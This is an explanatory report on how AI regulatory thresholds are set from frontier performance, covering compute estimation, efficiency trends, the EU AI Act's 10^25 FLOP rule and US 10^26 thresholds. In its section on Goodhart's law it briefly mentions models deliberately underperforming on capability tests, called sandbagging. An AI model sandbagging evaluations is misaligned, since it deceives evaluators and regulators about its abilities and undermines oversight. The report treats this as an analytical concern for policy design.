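# Setting AI capability and compute thresholds from frontier performance

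## What it means to set a threshold from the frontier

An AI threshold is a value of some measure above which a duty, test, restriction or label applies to an AI system. The best-known example is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that number poses "systemic risk". The threshold identifies which models deserve extra scrutiny. Developers release far more models than any regulator can examine closely, so someone has to make that choice, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the models are.

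*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) placed the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 was at the lower end of that range. Lawmakers, companies and benchmark designers have set many thresholds this way, by looking at the best existing systems and choosing a level near them.

"Frontier" can mean the best-performing systems at a given time or the largest ones, and these are not always the same. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, according to *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. Yet GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5, at 2.65 against 2.09, on the capability scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) computed from 38 tests.

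### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

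Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb does well enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. Compute appeals to regulators in large part because a developer knows both N and D before the run starts.

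The rule covers pre-training, the large initial run. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together called post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave post-training out of the count, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the pre-training compute and rarely more than 14%. They knew that these methods could still improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Their advice is now dated, because a count that stops at pre-training omits work that at least one leading developer has deliberately expanded. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

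### What else a line can measure

Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

Benchmark scores, which compare models on a standard set of questions or tasks, are a more direct measure of what people worry about than compute is. Safety tests are more direct still, because evaluators probe for a particular dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. But evaluators need a model to test, so the results come late. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results, and a model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as a first filter, since it is available early and takes little effort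 to measure, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### Where to put the line

Once a regulator has chosen a measure, the easiest way to set a threshold is to pick a number near the level of today's best or largest system and keep it until someone amends it. This fixed threshold can be above or below the frontier. According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold above the frontier covers only unprecedented models and may miss risky ones that already exist. Setting it below the frontier adds a margin of safety but also means paperwork for models that turn out to be harmless.

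A frontier-connected threshold is a rule rather than a fixed number. The rule might cover, for instance, every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date. When a developer completes a larger run, the threshold rises without new legislation.

A harm-based threshold is set according to the damage models could do. If evaluators concluded that models beyond some level of skill could help a novice make a pathogen, the threshold would be set at that level, or at the compute needed to reach it, regardless of what the leading developers had built by then. This is the most principled option and the hardest to carry out. Heim and Koessler regard risk estimates as the ideal basis for decisions about safeguards but still "highly immature", since there is little historical data and a very large number of scenarios to cover. They describe regulators as acting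 on the suspicion that large models might be dangerous. Nobody yet knows the level at which serious harm begins, which partly explains why snapshots are so common, since they only require looking up the largest training run.

A snapshot threshold can serve in place of both alternatives when a regulator first sets it, because it marks both the frontier and a level of ability that seemed worrying at the time. It may stop doing so as systems change.

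### Two drifts

Take a line at 10^25 FLOP and assume that the largest training run in the world sits exactly on it.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a figure of 4 to 5 times a year for recent growth in training compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5 times for the most compute-intensive models. If the largest run starts at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and grows 4.5 times a year, it reaches 4.5 × 10^25 after one year, 2 × 10^26 after two and 9.1 × 10^26 after three, about 90 times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold.

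Smaller developers cross a fixed compute threshold after the leaders do, partly because computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs roughly $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the same run would cost about $2.6 million three years later. A threshold that at first covered only a few rich companies ends up covering firms far behind them.

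Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency improves as better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that required 10^25 FLOP requires 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and about 3.7 × 10^23 after three. A developer can then train a model as capable as those the threshold first covered, using 1/27 of the threshold compute.

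These drifts do not cancel out, even though one is a reason to raise the threshold and the other a reason to lower it. After three years, a regulator who wanted to keep up with the largest runs would have to move the threshold from 10^25 to about 9 × 10^26, while one who wanted to keep it at the original level of capability would have to move it to 3.7 × 10^23. These two values differ by a factor of about 2,500, and leaving the threshold at 10^25 achieves neither aim. Setting the original threshold from a snapshot of the frontier did not require choosing between them.

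Heim and Koessler note that lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient keeps it tied to a given capability but also brings in start-ups and academics, so efficiency gains can also be a reason to raise it. They add that a given capability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, which would make the rate of efficiency gains an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments might restrain advanced AI, takes the firmer position that a threshold meant to stop catastrophically dangerous models must fall as such models take less compute to train. If this continues, someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, which no compute threshold would catch.

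### How fast efficiency improves

The factor of 3 a year in the worked example comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho and colleagues' benchmark study estimates 6 times a year, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times. Over three years, a rate of 3 compounds to a factor of 27, a rate of 6 to 216, and rates of 16 to 60 to between 4,096 and 216,000.

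| Estimate | Gain per year | Models and stage covered | Later cost of a capability that took 10^25 FLOP three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2012–2023, pre-training | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6× | Best-performing models, mostly pre-training | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, December 2025, median | 16× | 2023–2025, including post-training | 2.4 × 10^21 |
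| MIRI, December 2025, weighted mean | 60× | 2023–2025, including post-training | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom row is very hard to believe. A single A100 at its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in under two days, so the row implies that one chip will soon reproduce over a weekend what took an entire data centre three years earlier. The factor of 60 may describe a short period of rapid gains among recent models, but it is not a rate to compound for years.

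Part of the spread comes from method. Ho and colleagues assume that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the return to extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe but differ in how much compute they used. They also track how fast b rises among the best-performing models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) each year, which is about 6. This result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Estimating k from each family separately gives yearly factors of 5 and 4 for the first two families and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

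Scher assumes less about how compute and capability relate. For each score level on a composite benchmark index, he lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to them. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a mean using his own subjective weights gives a factor of 60. The individual slopes range from a factor of about 2 a year to about 30,000.

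In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought that range suggested the method was unreliable, and suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models known for using a lot of compute, were driving the result. Scher reran the numbers without them, and the mean fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the criticism but still worried that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The commenter then forecast that, a year after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that reached roughly the same score with the least training compute would have used about a thirteenth as much. The two ended up fairly close on the number and agreed that 3 is too low for what Scher was measuring.

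He was measuring catch-up, or how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is instead how much the leading systems would improve from better methods if compute stayed fixed. Catch-up can be faster because a follower can train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) cites an early example, DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

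For a fixed compute threshold, the catch-up rate is the one that matters, because the worry is that someone will rebuild an old capability with less compute than the threshold. But a distilled model needs a teacher model to learn from. If much of the fast catch-up comes from distillation, a large training run has usually crossed the threshold first, so regulators can still use the threshold as a warning that a capability is coming, even when it cannot stop the capability from spreading.

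A single yearly rate may also not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. As Epoch AI reports the results, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If gains keep growing with scale in this way, part of what looks like steady invention is a few old ideas helping more in larger runs, and a rate measured on small models may be wrong at 10^25 FLOP. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this too rests on a long extrapolation.

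Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The factor of 3 in the worked example is therefore cautious, and the true slippage below a fixed threshold is probably faster.

### Obsolescence and distorted incentives

Both drifts make a threshold obsolete. Its number stays the same while the models it covers change, until it covers too many systems or the wrong ones. Benchmarks become obsolete through saturation, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

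A threshold can also fail because of how the people subject to it behave. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people have a reason to aim at it. The measure was informative because it changed along with something harder to observe, but people who aim at it find ways to change the measure without changing the other thing.

How easily a threshold can be gamed depends on the measure. A developer who wants to stay under a capability threshold can build a model that does poorly on the official test but well at the work the test is meant to measure. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tying the threshold to the leading model adds a ratchet effect, since good results today raise the threshold later. Heim and Koessler think compute is harder to game, because with given methods a developer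 who cuts compute also cuts capability. Distillation complicates this because, as Epoch AI notes, the compute used to train the teacher model is not usually counted in the student's total. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model distilled from it, whose reported compute would be accurate but unremarkable.

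## The EU's 10^25 line and the "most advanced models" test

European lawmakers described the models that worry them most using a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute and a comparison with other models. Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in "the most advanced models". This comparison is the definition, and the compute threshold is a proxy for it. When negotiators settled the text in late 2023, both tests probably identified much the same few models. Developers have since trained far larger ones, and a model can now exceed the threshold while being far less capable than the best.

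A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes with the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The model's provider is the company or other body that puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against cyberattack. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the technical documentation required of others, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk.

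### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total as well as pre-training. The European Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as work on the same model. If a provider trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added 2 × 10^24 a year later, it could not count the later training as a separate project, and the model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold.

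Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will, which can happen before training starts. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the large training run and to send the notification then if the estimate is over the line. The notification has to give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is under the line must keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's development.

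A model that crosses the line is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Along with its notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. It also gives weight to how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of being accepted as an exception than one at 10^26.

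The Commission has ruled out safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as a reason to leave a model out of the class. Safeguards do help a provider meet its duties once the model is in the class. Those duties apply while the Commission considers a provider's case for leaving the model out. If the Commission accepts the case, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

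In practice, notification is due before there is good evidence of what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that a provider may struggle to make its case before the model exists, and suggests that it could compare the planned design with existing models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, adds that a provider may have to show that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge, under criteria that leave the Commission wide discretion. A company with a mediocre model slightly above the line might reasonably decide that accepting the duties costs less than contesting them.

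### Where the numbers came from

Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" and doesn't estimate the harm that models of that size might do. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose it to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting, which would tie the threshold to the leading models of 2023. This is an inference by outside experts, not a negotiator's account, but it is consistent with Heim and Koessler's range for the frontier of mid-2024, which has 10^25 at its lower end.

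The European Commission was more open about how it derived a second, lower threshold. The Act imposes lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, on all providers of general-purpose models, but its definition of such a model contains no figure. In July 2025 the Commission said a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission started from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, then looked up how much compute developers typically use to train a model of that size. By the 6 × N × D rule, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to a billion-parameter model trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

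This figure was also a snapshot, and it changed when the Commission changed the sample. Its reference list for the public consultation included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission then dropped those models, which it considered unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had built them purely for research, and raised the threshold as a result. Any threshold set from existing systems depends on which systems are included.

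The EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose AI models is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech doesn't meet the definition, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number would have treated modifiers of large and small models differently.

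The modifier often does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. In that case, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold, which for an original with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a third of its actual compute would be about 1.7 × 10^26. A modifier without that information would face a line about 50 times lower than one who had it. The gap will widen as the largest models grow, unless the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold.

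A third of the original model's training compute is also a high threshold for a modification. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. A separate company doing that work on the finished base model would have used about a quarter as much compute as the original developer, which is below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as forward-looking.

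### "Most advanced" as of when?

Article 3(64) contains no date, so the "most advanced models" could mean those that were most advanced at the time of drafting or those that are most advanced when somebody applies the test. The first reading fixes the standard at roughly the abilities of the leading models of 2023. Under the second, the standard rises as the leading models improve.

The fixed reading becomes unworkable quite quickly, because efficiency gains let more and more developers match the leading models of 2023, and all of their models would fall into a class that lawmakers meant for only a few. The reading still has some appeal. If the 2023 leaders were capable enough to need extra care, an equally capable model released today presumably needs it too, and a fixed standard is easier to plan around.

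Heim and Koessler argued for the present-day reading in 2024, and the text supports it well. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", which would be an odd instruction if the standard behind them were fixed. In the later study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors add a practical reason. Efficiency gains make it harder every year to use compute to track a given level of capability, but compute remains a fair guide to which models are at the frontier. They would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

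The European Commission took the same view in its July 2025 guidelines. It expects the level of capabilities that counts as most advanced to change over time, and it compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification. The guidelines establish how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also did not say how many models can be "amongst" the most advanced at once, so the provider of the fifteenth most advanced model cannot tell whether its model qualifies.

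### Losing the label without becoming safer

Under the present-day reading, two equally capable models can be treated differently. Suppose company A notifies the Commission of a model in 2025, when the model is among the best in the world, and takes on the full set of duties. In 2027 company B finishes a model with exactly the same abilities, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. B's model is over the line, so B has to notify too. But by then a dozen far better models exist, and B can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, B's model avoids the label even though it could cause the same harm as A's.

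A may have to keep the label for longer. Under the guidelines, a provider can contest the presumption when it notifies. Article 52(5) also allows a provider to ask for a reassessment later, but only if the Commission designated the model by an individual decision, and the provider must wait six months and give new reasons. The guidelines set out no comparable way for a model that entered the class by crossing the compute line to leave it once rivals have overtaken it. Providers of two equally capable models could therefore have different duties because they notified on different dates.

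This is defensible. By 2027 regulators will have learned a good deal from A's evaluations, and they may prefer to assign their limited staff to models nobody understands yet. Society may also have adapted, for instance by using newer models to find and fix the software flaws that A's model could exploit.

The test, however, does not check whether any adaptation has taken place. If B's model could help a novice make a pathogen, a dozen better models would not reduce that danger and might add to it. B's argument would still succeed, because it depends only on the model's rank. Erben and colleagues leave open whether regulators mainly want to see new capabilities early or to cover every model that has reached a certain level. A standard that moves with the leading models suits the first aim. For the second, regulators need another way to cover models that are dangerous without being exceptional.

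### Designation below the line

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models in that class, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and Recital 111 gives examples: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

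For company B's model, the important word is "impact". The bar for equivalent capabilities rises as the leading models improve, as it does in the definition. But impact depends partly on how many people use a model, so the Commission could designate a widely used model even after better ones had overtaken it. It would be harder to designate a little-used model with a dangerous skill on this basis.

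ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is a useful test of how far designation extends. EvolutionaryScale trained it with roughly 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument for designating such a model is that 10^25 FLOP reflects what general language models need to become very capable, and a specialised biological model might become dangerous with much less because it uses all its compute on one field.

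The argument is reasonable as a matter of risk, but the Act lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 generates proteins, not language, pictures or video, so it does not meet the indicative test in the guidelines. The closest examples in the guidelines are models of weather patterns and other physical systems, which the Commission places outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission allows exceptions for models that fail the test but still perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Someone who wanted ESM3 designated would have to persuade the Commission that different kinds of protein design are distinct tasks. Designation seems better suited to an efficient language model trained with, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP than to the specialised models that people often want designated.

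### Reasons to move the line up or down

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold by a delegated act, which can amend details of a law without reopening the whole law. The lawmakers gave algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. They did not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, and the two examples do not obviously support the same change, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper computation is a reason to raise it.

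The fullest attempt to sort this out is a study by Erben and colleagues, one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published in October 2025. The centre had assembled a pool of outside experts to help apply the Act. Its editors stress that the studies express their authors' opinions, not the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues find that algorithmic efficiency is the main reason to lower the threshold. They weigh this against society's adaptation and the regulator's limited capacity. The enforcement authority can examine only so many models thoroughly, and forecasts put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in the hundreds, so it could soon have more than it can handle. They also worry that the costs of a low threshold may burden research institutions and small developers whose models are not at the frontier.

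They favour raising the line to 10^26 FLOP, a figure also used in American rules. At 10^25, they argue, the Commission would scrutinise too many models, including some from previous generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to set a line that still works after another doubling.

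When capabilities spread to smaller models, the study advises regulators to rely on other legal tools and to lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold would cover many old models as well as the new efficient ones, and regulators might then need to add a condition, such as a date of development, to exclude the old ones.

The study also considers setting the line one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, so that it moves without a new decision. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the line would be 5 × 10^25. This is five times the present threshold but half the fixed number the study recommends, so the choice between the two also affects how many models are covered on the first day. The study identifies several drawbacks to the automatic rule: developers would find it hard to plan, leading companies could influence the line through what they disclose, and the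 rule would ignore efficiency gains. The main text leans towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously, because its staff would build up knowledge that a periodic committee would lack.

The capacity argument for 10^26 is strong if the aim is to find the leaders, since a list of hundreds of models is a poor way of finding 10 or 20. The technical premises are weaker. The proposal assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though it acknowledges high uncertainty. Compute growth of four to five times a year exceeds the older estimate of a threefold yearly efficiency gain, but not the estimates of 6 and 16 times that Ho and colleagues and MIRI published at the end of 2025.

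They also considered the possibility that developers would stop enlarging their base models and get most of their improvement from post-training that needs little compute. They wrote that this would make compute thresholds ineffective, but they saw no sign of it happening. GPT-5, which outscored GPT-4.5 on less training compute, is at least a partial sign. A leading model of this kind is more likely to fall below a higher threshold, so regulators who adopted 10^26 would have to be more willing to use designation than they need to be at 10^25.

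### Measuring capability directly

If the definition is about capabilities, regulators could test for them directly instead of measuring compute, and the Act already allows this. Under Article 51(1)(a), they are to evaluate high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, and the Commission can specify those tools in a delegated act. The Commission had not done this when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so compute was the only trigger for notification, apart from a large modification of a model already in the class.

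Another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describes a method for identifying the most advanced models. The method starts with existing models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks and applies principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A few combinations can stand in for the whole set because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Regulators could then rank models on this condensed measure to see which are among the most advanced.

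Classifying models by benchmark rank would exclude a large but mediocre model and include a small but excellent one. A company that had used a lot of compute to little effect would have good reason to want this test. The main objection is that it offers too little legal certainty. A developer learns its model's benchmark scores only after the training run, and the model's rank depends on what competitors have released in the meantime. The result would also depend on which benchmarks regulators chose. They would have to replace benchmarks as models saturated them, which could move a model across the line even though the model hadn't changed.

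The European Commission showed similar caution over its lower threshold. It called compute an imperfect proxy but decided that a precise list of capabilities was not feasible, and that the many developers who must classify their own models need conditions that are simple to check. For systemic risk, it uses compute to decide who must notify it and capability evidence to help decide who is exempt. This gives companies certainty at the stage where they need it most, but a small, highly capable model triggers no notification and is classified as a systemic risk only if the Commission notices it.

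### Where the number stands in 2026

The EU has not changed its 10^25 threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months and saw the issue as an early test of whether the EU can keep its rules current without making them unpredictable.

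Lawmakers left the 10^25 threshold unchanged when they amended the AI Act that summer through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and in the version of 27 July 2026 Article 51 has no such mark and still contains the figure 10^25. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's power to enforce the duties, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, when the threshold was still the one lawmakers had set for the models of 2023.

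It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has designated any model below the line or accepted any provider's rebuttal. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets and other confidential information. Even a complete list would reveal little about rebuttals, because models with accepted rebuttals would be absent, as would models whose providers never notified the Commission.

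## The 10^26 line in United States orders and laws

American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. It comes from Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the federal government about models that might threaten national security. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the requirement covered and to update the definition regularly, with 10^26 applying only until the first definition was issued (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois have since put the 10^26 threshold into their laws.

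### A threshold above every existing model

No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation. The order required companies developing or intending to develop a covered model to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Because the threshold was slightly above the largest existing models, it gave officials early notice of the next generation without requiring paperwork for models already on sale.

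The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ESM3, the protein-design model that fits awkwardly into the EU's definition, used about ten times that much. A separate threshold for a specialised field is a simple way to cover such models, but the order did not explain how its drafters chose either figure.

Owners also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with fast connections between its machines and a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% of that speed, it would take about a month. The rule therefore identified places where someone could complete a covered training run within weeks.

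### The cost test in SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which went well beyond reporting. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" and clarified developers' legal liability. It used the 10^26 threshold but also had a cost condition. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the covered models as those costing at least $100 million in computing power to train.

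A cost test exempts small developers and raises the effective compute threshold as chips improve. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP implies roughly $70 million for 10^26, so $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. The threshold would rise far more slowly than the largest training runs grow, but the test would exclude developers who reached 10^26 only because computation had become cheap.

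Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would also have produced a new covered model, as Pistillo and colleagues explain. This threshold was fixed, whereas the European Commission's later rule uses a third of the original model's compute. For an original model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold would have been only 6% of that compute.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, directed a state agency to revise the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. This contradicts Arnold and Bernardo's (2025) claim, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that the bill's final draft had no way to update its thresholds except an adjustment for inflation.

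Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reports that he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the risks it poses.

### Model weights and open rivals

The Commerce Department used 10^26 again in January 2025, in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Besides limiting chip exports, the framework required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps them private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model.

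The department exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight one. If a developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and somebody then published the weights of a stronger model, the closed model would no longer have needed a licence. As open models improved, the rule would have stopped covering weaker closed models without officials having to choose a new number.

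This comparison is easier to defend than the one in the EU's definition. An export licence is meant to keep a capability away from someone, and it achieves little if that person can download something better. A duty to test a model or report accidents is still useful when better models exist. But the licence rule depended on open models being good substitutes for closed ones, which might not be true when a closed model has one unusually dangerous skill.

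The rule had little time to have an effect, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

### SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test

Maldonado identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, a few weeks before anyone released a model above its main threshold. The order had also covered planned models, so the threshold still had some use while the order was in force.

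In California, Newsom appointed a working group of academics after his veto. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group said in its June 2025 report that regulators should look beyond compute to a model's capabilities, level of risk and effects after release, such as the number of commercial users. The group also wanted thresholds that could change with the technology.

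The law that followed, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold. Biden had set it above the training compute of every existing model, but when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the largest known training run, for Grok 4, had used about five times that amount.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, counts compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. A developer of a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

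California's law requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and, when releasing a new model, to publish basic information about it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous. California therefore sets the compute threshold that brings a developer under the law but lets large developers set the capability thresholds that guide their safeguards.

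The revenue test is a better measure of a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance than of how dangerous its models might be. A start-up with no sales can raise enough from investors to pay for a 10^26 FLOP run, and its model could be as risky as one from a company with billions in revenue. Under SB 53 the start-up would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to write a framework.

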